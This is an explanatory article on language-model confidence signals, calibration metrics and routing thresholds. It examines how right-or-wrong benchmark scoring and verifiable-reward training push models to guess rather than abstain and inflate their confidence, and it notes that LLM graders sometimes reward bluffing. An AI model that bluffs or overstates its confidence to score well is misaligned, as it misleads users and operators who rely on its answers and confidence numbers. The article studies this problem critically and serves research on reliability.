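# Confident wrong answers from language models: training incentives and confidence as a routing signal

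## Confidence, calibration and routing: what the words mean

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. It answers a question by producing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some of its answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads just like a right one. Developers therefore try to give each answer a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. Many systems use that number for routing, which means deciding, for each query, who or what handles the answer.

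For example, a customer-support system might send the model's answer whenever its confidence exceeds 0.9 and pass every other query to an employee. A customer asks whether the shop takes back opened headsets. The model answers yes with a confidence of 0.97, so the system sends the answer, even though the shop does not take them back.

One such error does not prove that the number is inaccurate. If the system sends out a hundred answers at 0.97 and ninety-seven are right, the number is accurate and this customer happened to get one of the three wrong answers. If only seventy are right, the number is too high. Whether wrong answers tend to get lower numbers than right ones is a separate question. If they don't, no threshold, at 0.9 or elsewhere, can separate the two.

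### Four signals, and who can read them

Token confidence is the probability a model assigns to the words of its own answer. The model computes a probability for every possible next token at every step, so this signal exists whether or not anyone asks for it. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

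Long answers multiply more factors below 1 and so come out lower. Researchers usually correct for this by taking the $T$-th root, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. (Perplexity, another common measure, is 1 divided by that mean.)

A model's token confidence in an answer depends partly on the text that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the preceding text, for five open models on four question-answering datasets. When the answer followed the bare question, token confidence averaged 0.149, and a random right answer scored higher than a random wrong one 57% of the time. When the answer followed the prompt that had originally produced it, confidence averaged 0.732, and the right answer scored higher 76% of the time.

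Stated confidence is what a model reports, in words or as a number, when asked. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a typical prompt, which requests a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess is correct. The reply is generated text, and the wording of the request affects it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels, and a choice between passing and answering with a penalty for errors. No two formats had a rank correlation above 0.25. On the 0–100 scale, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. This is close to saturation, where nearly all answers receive the same high confidence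 and no threshold can separate them.

Those models have at most 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones. But large commercial models are also sensitive to wording. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had ten of them judge whether a text was faithful to its source. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank for all ten when the prompt included a warning that the model had been overconfident in past evaluations. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 11.2% to 4.0%.

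Agreement is the share of repeated samples from a model that give the same answer. It requires no access to the model's internals, but the operator pays for every sample, and ten samples can yield only ten different scores. A model that has learned a common error can also repeat it in all ten samples. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points to one response, comparing answers across models, since different models often make different errors.

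P(True) requires a second call to the model. The operator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probability of the token "A". P(True) resembles stated confidence, but operators can compute it only if they can see token probabilities.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can see its token probabilities. Customers of a hosted model can see them only if the provider returns them, and providers have been restricting access. In Hsiao's survey of models released up to March 2026, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return the twenty most likely tokens at each step with their probabilities, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return five, and only in some configurations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returns token probabilities, but Gemini 3.0 Pro does not. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them.

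The newest models continue to restrict access to token probabilities. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them from the GPT-6 models only with reasoning switched off, which the top model, GPT-6 Astra, doesn't allow. On Google's forum, a developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether their absence was a bug. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them.

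An operator who builds on these models is left with stated confidence and agreement. The customer with the headset has less to go on. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that users and downstream programs see only the generated text, so they have to go by its wording: a stated percentage if there is one, a hedge, a refusal, or a flat assertion.

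### Calibration and ranking, on ten answers

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Ranking is how reliably right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The table below shows three confidence signals for the same ten invented answers, seven of which are right. Answer 3 can represent the headset example.

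| Answer | Outcome | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 4 | right | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 6 | right | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 7 | right | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 9 | right | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

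**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Signal A's answers fall into three of ten equal-width bins. Ten equal-width bins are a common choice, and *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) also uses them. The top bin holds five answers with an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.17. The next holds three, with an average confidence of 0.76 and an accuracy of 0.667, and the last holds two, with 0.55 and 0.50. The sum of the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers, is 0.085 + 0.028 + 0.010 = 0.123. Confidence exceeds accuracy in all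 three bins, so Signal A is overconfident.

A known weakness of ECE is that it depends on an arbitrary choice of bins. With twenty bins instead of ten, the same ten answers give Signal A an ECE of 0.303. The effect is this large because there are only ten answers, but some effect remains in real test sets, so published figures that use different bins are not strictly comparable.

**The Brier score** needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

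$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Signal A has a Brier score of 0.208, where lower is better, and answer 3 alone accounts for almost half of that. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $q$, the expected score is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(q-p)$, which is zero only at $q = p$. For $p = 0.7$, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0.97 gives 0.283.

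**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Under Signal A, two right answers outrank answer 3, six outrank answer 8 and all seven outrank answer 10. The right answer therefore ranks higher in 15 of the 21 pairs, which gives a score of 0.714. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

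| | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.123 | 0 | 0.262 |
| Brier score | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.254 |
| AUROC | 0.714 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answers above 0.9 | 5, of which 1 wrong | none | 10, of which 3 wrong |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use Signal B as an example to distinguish calibration from accuracy. It comes from a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The signal is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting, because any threshold accepts either every answer or none. Signal C is badly overconfident, and the support system's threshold of 0.9 would let all three errors through. But it sorts the answers perfectly, so a threshold of 0.95 would send out the seven right ones and hold back the three wrong ones.

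The two faults differ in how easily an operator can fix them. Recalibration uses labelled examples to fit a correction that maps raw confidence to observed accuracy. It could turn Signal C's 0.98 and 0.92 into values near 1 and 0, but it can't help Signal B, because it would map every 0.7 to the same new number. ECE alone doesn't show this difference. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) illustrates this with a model that is right half the time. Reporting 0.5 for every answer gives an ECE of zero, the same as an oracle that reports 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. Reporting 0.75 for right answers and 0.25 for wrong ones gives a worse ECE than either, even though it separates right answers from wrong ones completely.

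The Brier score mixes both properties, which is why Signals A and B nearly tie on it. Statisticians split it into three terms:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability measures calibration error, resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers. Signal B has zero reliability and zero resolution terms, so its score of 0.210 comes entirely from the uncertainty term.

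Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared signals on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The ECE of stated confidence was low because it stayed near the average accuracy, much as Signal B does. Someone choosing a router's signal by ECE would have picked stated confidence, which was the wrong choice here.

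Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful for deployment, because a user who reads "90%" needs that number to be accurate. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, a measure of ranking, on the grounds that stated confidence and agreement can order answers well even when their numerical scale is off. Calibration seems more important when a person reads the number. Ranking matters more for a router whose operator can set the threshold on labelled data, because changing the threshold can't fix a bad ordering.

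An operator will rarely find either figure in a developer's documentation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

### Where confidence routes decisions

The simplest router accepts an answer if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, for example by replying "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions it answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it improves accuracy on the questions still answered if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

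A cascade tries a cheap model first and escalates to an expensive one when the cheap model's confidence falls below a threshold. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), by Do Rosario and Atef of the software company CustomGPT.ai, describes a cascade they built to check whether a document supports a claim. The cheap model is a specialised verifier that returns a verdict with a probability, and the expensive one is GPT-6 Astra, which costs 187 times as much per claim.

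In their set-up, a verifier that gives a claim a probability $p = 0.03$ of having support is very confident that the claim is unsupported. The relevant confidence for escalation is therefore the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, and the relevant AUROC measures how well that confidence separates the verifier's right verdicts from its wrong ones. In their data, the probability separated supported from unsupported claims better than it separated right verdicts from wrong ones.

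A system can also use confidence to decide how long a single model works on a question. In the design that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested, the model first gives a direct answer with a confidence score $s$. If $s$ is at or above a threshold $\tau$, the system keeps the answer. Otherwise, the model answers again with step-by-step reasoning, which uses more tokens.

An agent is a system that uses a model to carry out actions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe confidence as the signal for whether an agent should act, ask the user or stop. *The ACUTE Protocol* gives the example of an agent that trades shares, whose operator might require a confidence above 0.9 before letting it make a trade. Other systems respond to low confidence by handing the case to a person, like the employee in the support example, or by running a further check. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support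 from Clinical Narratives* (2026), which covers the sorting of clinical notes into six diagnostic categories, for example, uses confidence to choose which predictions to verify.

All of these compare a score with a threshold, which an operator should choose based on the consequences of errors, escalations and abstentions.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text to predict each next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is a proper scoring rule, so it pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies of words in the text, which may not reflect what is true. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models at this stage, known as base models, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

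Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with fine-tuning on examples of good answers and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, is scored on each and shifts towards what scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, the developer trains a reward model to predict their preferences, and the reward model scores the language model's answers. RLHF rewards an assured tone to the extent that raters like it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing OpenAI's report on GPT-4, say that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even where accuracy improves.

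Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution or running tests on code. In the plain version, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns 0, so a guess never scores lower than an abstention. The reward also ignores any confidence the model states. *ConfTuner* (2025) starts from the same gap, that developers do not explicitly train models to state their confidence, and *Position* (2026) cites two studies in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning.

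## Theory: what right-or-wrong scoring rewards

Most benchmarks score finished models the way the plain RLVR reward does, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues argue that this scoring helps explain why models keep giving confident wrong answers. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

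They argue that pretraining produces hallucinations, by which they mean plausible falsehoods, even when the training data contains no errors, and that scoring then gives developers a reason to build models that guess. The effect of scoring on the confidence number that a router reads needs a separate derivation, because neither claim covers it.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Pretraining rewards a base model for matching the distribution of its training text. A model that always replied "I don't know", or only recited true sentences from its training data, would avoid errors but match that distribution poorly. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing the task of generating valid text with the task of recognising it.

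Take a finite set of plausible texts, some valid (the set $V$) and the rest errors (the set $E$). The training distribution $p$ contains only valid texts. The model's distribution is $\hat{p}$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it gives to errors. The recognition task is a yes-or-no test, "is this output valid?". Half of the test items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test: it accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it gets wrong, then

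$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|,$$

where $T$ is the set of texts that the model accepts.

The model can make two kinds of mistake on the test: accepting an error or rejecting a valid text. Each error it accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates that error with probability above $1/|E|$, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate. The valid texts it rejects make up $p(B)/2$ of the test, where $B$ is everything below the threshold. The model gives $B$ a probability of at least $p(B) - \delta$. At most $|V|/|E|$ of that goes to valid texts, because there are $|V|$ valid texts in total and the model gives each one in $B$ a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $p(B) - \delta - |V|/|E|$, goes to errors. Adding the contributions from the two kinds of mistake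 gives the bound.

A birthday example shows how tight the bound is. (The numbers in this and later worked cases are illustrative, not published results.) Suppose the training data never mentions a certain person's birthday, but answers drawn from the training distribution always give the true date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know". A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates gives each one 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects the true date, which makes up half of the test examples, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$. The bound is $1 - 2/364 = 0.9945$, and the model's actual error rate is $364/365 = 0.9973$.

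A model that always replies "I don't know" to the same question makes no errors. But it puts all of its probability on a reply that the training distribution never produces, so $\delta = 1$. With $\delta$ this large, the bound falls below zero and doesn't require any errors.

Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every text in $T$ by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. At $s = 1$, the pretraining loss changes with $s$ at the rate $\hat{p}(T) - p(T)$, whose absolute value is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, slightly raising or lowering $s$ would reduce the loss, and training should already have made that improvement if the model is flexible enough.

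For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues express the floor on errors in terms of how often each fact appears. The singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

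where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next draw from a distribution will be something new by the share of past draws that occurred only once. If 20% of the birthday examples are singletons, about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people the model has never read about. It can do no better than chance on those.

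The floor is close to 20% only for large data sets. With a million examples, the third term is 0.118 and the guaranteed floor is below 8%. With a billion, the term is 0.005 and the floor is about 19%. The setting is also idealised, because each fact can be written in only one way and test questions follow the same distribution as the training data.

Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the problem. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a learner that memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. This learner has $\delta = 0$ but still errs at about the singleton rate, because it has learned how often people say "I don't know" to such questions rather than to say it whenever it doesn't know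 the answer.

Some errors have other causes. Models often invent book and article references, even though real references usually appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

None of this makes errors unavoidable in a finished system. The preprint gives the example of a question-answer database with a calculator attached, which never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to any question it can't answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) instead claims that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. Its proof lists all computable models and then defines a "true" function that differs from the $i$-th model's output on the $i$-th input, so no model on the list can answer every question correctly. But the proof counts any output other than the true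 value as a hallucination, including "I don't know". If a hallucination is defined more narrowly as a plausible falsehood, a model can avoid it by abstaining, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain on the birthdays it has never seen, but under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining always lowers its expected score. Suppose a grader gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong answers and abstentions. The set of possible responses is finite and at least one is right, so whatever the test-taker believes about the answer key, some response has a probability $p > 0$ of being right. That response has an expected score of $p$. Abstaining always scores 0, so it is never optimal, even when the best guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

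A comparison in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the preprint, shows the size of the effect on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini leads by two percentage points. If each right answer earned 1 point, deducting even 0.05 points per wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a deduction of 1 point, o4-mini would average −0.51 per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.04, both below the zero a model would score by abstaining on everything.

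Subtracting points for errors is an old remedy, familiar from exams such as earlier versions of the American SAT. Let an error cost $L$ points and an abstention score 0. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p - (1-p)L$, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t.$$

Solving for the penalty gives $L = t/(1-t)$. An examiner who wants answers only above 50% confidence should subtract 1 point for an error. For 75% the penalty is 3, and for 90% it is 9. The preprint's penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold is a misprint, since 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, and the *Nature* version has 3. The table shows the expected score for answering. Abstaining is better wherever that score is negative.

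| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t = 0$) | Penalty 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t = 0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention $t$ and an error 0. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-t/(1-t)$ for an error.

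Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty for a wrong answer, which makes the rubric open. If the penalty is hidden, a high one favors cautious models and a low one favors bold models, so no single model is best unless it is always right. If the question states the penalty, one model can adapt to each. In their trial with four frontier models, a simple method of reducing errors lowered accuracy but raised scores under open rubrics.

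Penalties of this kind reward good decisions at a threshold, which is less than rewarding an accurate confidence number. At $t = 0.75$, a model that is 76% sure and a model that is 99% sure should both answer, and they get the same score if they are right. Varying the threshold recovers the missing information. Suppose a model answers whenever its own estimate $q$ exceeds $t$, and the examiner picks $t$ at random between 0 and 1, with partial credit $t$ for abstaining. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

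$$\int_0^q p\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = qp + \frac{1-q^2}{2}.$$

The derivative with respect to $q$ is $p - q$, so the best policy is to act on the true probability. Apart from terms that don't depend on $q$, this is the Brier score multiplied by −½. The preprint uses the term "behavioural calibration" for a model that abstains correctly at every stated threshold. An auditor can check for it without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

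Few influential benchmarks penalise errors or credit abstentions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten that appeared on four leaderboards in June 2025: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, WildBench, BBH, the hardest level of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. An abstention may still get only a 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a "fair" reply that contains hallucinations gets a 5 or 6.

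Several of the ten also use a language model as the grader, and such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which rewards bluffing a little more. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers picked them for their influence, so the survey supports a claim about the best-known tests of mid-2025 but not about every test in use. HELM, the framework behind one of the leaderboards, includes a bias test on which "I don't know" is often the right answer, but that test is not on HELM's main leaderboard.

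### What the same reward does to confidence

The analysis so far covers only whether a model answers or abstains. A router also needs a confidence estimate for each answer, and right-or-wrong scoring affects stated confidence and token confidence differently.

A 0/1 reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the expected reward is the same whatever confidence the model reports. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in this objective lowers the confidence of a wrong answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. They add a proper scoring rule to the reward, so that higher confidence in a wrong answer reduces it.

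Right-or-wrong scoring does not depend on the confidence a model states. This does not by itself make stated confidence too high, but it lets the number drift as other things in the model change. If the number rises during training, the cause must be something other than a direct reward for stating a higher one, such as a side effect of learning to answer or, in RLHF, a reward model that scores assured wording higher.

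Token confidence is different, because the reward does act on it. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and let $b(a)$ be the chance that $a$ is right, given everything the model can tell about the question. The expected reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,b(a).$$

The expected reward is linear in the answer probabilities. Moving probability from answer $a$ to answer $a'$ changes it at the rate $b(a') - b(a)$, no matter how much has already moved. Shifting probability to the answer most likely to be correct therefore keeps raising the expected reward until that answer has all of it.

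Cross-entropy, the pretraining loss, is instead lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. The loss is $-\sum_a b(a)\log\pi(a)$, and moving probability from $a$ to $a'$ lowers it at the rate $b(a')/\pi(a') - b(a)/\pi(a)$. This gain shrinks as $\pi(a')$ grows and reaches zero when the two ratios are equal. At the minimum, all the ratios are equal, so $\pi = b$.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove a version of the linear result. They treat maximising the expected reward as a linear programme, with its optimum at a corner of the space of probability distributions, and conclude that every optimal model gives a single response with probability 1. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because if several responses are right, any split of the probability among them is also optimal.

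Their proof also concerns one fixed question. If a model puts all its probability on the right answer to that question, a confidence of 1 is justified, so this case doesn't explain overconfidence. To explain it, Ma and colleagues point to questions that differ only slightly from the training questions but have different answers. The simplest case is a set of questions that the model cannot tell apart.

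For example, answer A might be right for 40 of 100 such questions, B for 30 and C for 30. Because the questions look the same to the model, it must use the same probabilities for all of them. Training with cross-entropy leads to probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A model that samples from these is right 34% of the time ($0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2$). When it answers A, its token confidence is 0.4 and it is right 40% of the time, so the confidence is accurate. Training with the 0/1 reward leads the model to answer A every time, which raises accuracy to 40% but token confidence to 1.

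Developers often limit such drift with a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model, $\pi_0$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimum is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{\,b(a)/\beta}.$$

If the original model gives A a probability of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each, and $\beta$ is 0.05, then A's probability grows by a factor of $e^{(0.4-0.3)/0.05} = e^2 \approx 7.39$ relative to each of the others. It becomes $2.956/(2.956 + 0.6) \approx 0.83$.

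| Training objective | Token confidence in A | Accuracy when the answer is A | Accuracy over all sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0/1 reward, KL weight 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0/1 reward, KL weight 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0/1 reward, no KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The six-point gain in accuracy therefore leaves the model's confidence sixty points too high. Agreement across repeated samples is inflated too, because a model that always answers A gives A in every sample.

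Training can also make confidence worse at ranking answers by how likely they are to be right. Suppose there is a second set of questions on which the most likely answer is right 90% of the time. Without a KL penalty, token confidence tends to 1 on both sets, and no threshold can separate them. With the penalty at 0.05, the easier set still gets higher confidence (almost exactly 1 against 0.83), so an operator could recalibrate. But the penalty doesn't always preserve the correct ranking. If the beliefs on another set are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the same penalty gives the top answer a confidence of only about 0.55. That answer is right half of the time, yet it ranks below answer A, which has a confidence of 0.83 and is right 40% of the time. Under this objective, confidence depends heavily on the gap between the top answer and the other answers, which is a poor guide to how likely the top answer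 is to be right.

These are optima, and real training may stop well short of them. The calculation also treats each answer as a single choice, but a reasoning model writes out its steps first, and those steps may almost fully determine the answer. Its token confidence can then be close to 1 even if a second attempt would lead to a different answer.

There is evidence that pretraining with cross-entropy loss favours calibrated confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) group a model's sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and take the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on some set of questions but only 60% accurate. Lowering the probability of its most likely answer on those questions would reduce the pretraining loss. The researchers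 argue that pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict its answer before it starts writing. They prove one of the three steps in this argument and have partial proofs for the other two. In tests on models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but post-trained models and base models that reasoned step by step were not.

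Ma and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The linear argument predicts this rise, though the reward may not be the only cause. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes and received a log-likelihood reward, which is a proper scoring rule. Models trained with GRPO still became highly overconfident, while those trained with PPO or RLOO on the same reward were well calibrated. The paper traces the difference to a step in which GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of sampled answers. So some of the overconfidence after RLVR may come from the algorithm and would remain even with a better reward.

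### Two meanings of calibration

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated." They use "calibrated" to refer to $\delta$ rather than in its usual sense, so they are not arguing for inaccurate confidence numbers.

Nakkiran and colleagues use the usual definition, which they call confidence calibration and which must hold at every level of confidence. The measure $\delta$ uses a single threshold and compares how much probability the model and the training distribution each give to the texts above it. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration, similar to checking only whether a weather forecaster's average prediction matches the share of rainy days.

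Each property can hold without the other. Suppose a finished model answers only the birthday questions it knows, with a confidence of 1, and replies "I don't know" to the rest. Every answer it gives is right, so its confidence calibration is perfect. But if the training distribution always contains a date where the model abstains, $\delta$ is large. This is consistent with the theorem, because when $\mathrm{err}$ is near zero and the facts are unlearnable, only a large $\delta$ can satisfy the bound. "Poorly calibrated" here means that the model no longer imitates its training text, a change the developer wants.

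For the reverse case, suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 in its favourite date on half of the questions and 0.6 on the other half, with the remaining probability spread thinly over the other dates. The favourite is right on 60% of the first half and 90% of the second. On average, the model puts 0.75 on dates above the threshold, and those dates are right 75% of the time, so the theorem's calibration term $\delta$ is 0. But its ECE is 0.3 and its AUROC is 0.30, well below chance. A router that escalated low-confidence questions would escalate the ones the model is more likely to get right.

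So $\delta$ cannot show that a confidence signal is reliable. Calibration error, which Humanity's Last Exam reports alongside accuracy, also doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates, as Kalai and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error, though it never hallucinates. The first model is harmless behind a router, because none of its answers would pass a confidence threshold, but it is useless or worse to a person who ignores its stated confidence.

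### From leaderboards to training choices

The proof that guessing beats abstaining is sound, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker who wants a high score. Benchmarking a trained model doesn't change it. The scoring affects a model's behaviour only if developers choose data, training methods or model versions with those scores in mind.

Kalai and colleagues say that this happens throughout development. That is plausible, since developers publish these scores and compete on them, but the researchers do not measure the link. OpenAI is more careful in its post, writing that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations" but that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. The benchmark survey establishes that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. A direct test would select the best model from the same set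 of candidates twice, once by plain accuracy and once with a penalty for errors, and compare how often the two winners guess. The incentive is not decisive, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions and scored lower on accuracy as a result.

With RLVR, the 0/1 score is itself the training reward, so it favours guessing even without leaderboards and regardless of what the developer intends. Automatic checks work best for mathematics and code, and experiments are needed to show whether a tendency to guess there carries over to questions about birthdays or return policies.

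### What a guessing model may still know

Under 0/1 scoring, the best policy is to give the most likely answer, which requires some information about how likely the candidates are relative to each other. The scoring gives a model no reason to report that its best guess has a 40% chance of being right, but no direct reason to lose that information. A model that always answers may therefore still have information about which answers are guesses, just as a student who fills in every blank on an exam may know which ones they guessed.

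This information is more easily lost from token confidence, since the linear reward pushes the probabilities of all answers towards 1. But those probabilities may still differ slightly, which is enough to rank the answers. For example, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty on a modified version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. The trained model got 63% of the questions right. They then compared its stated confidence with the average probability of its answer tokens.

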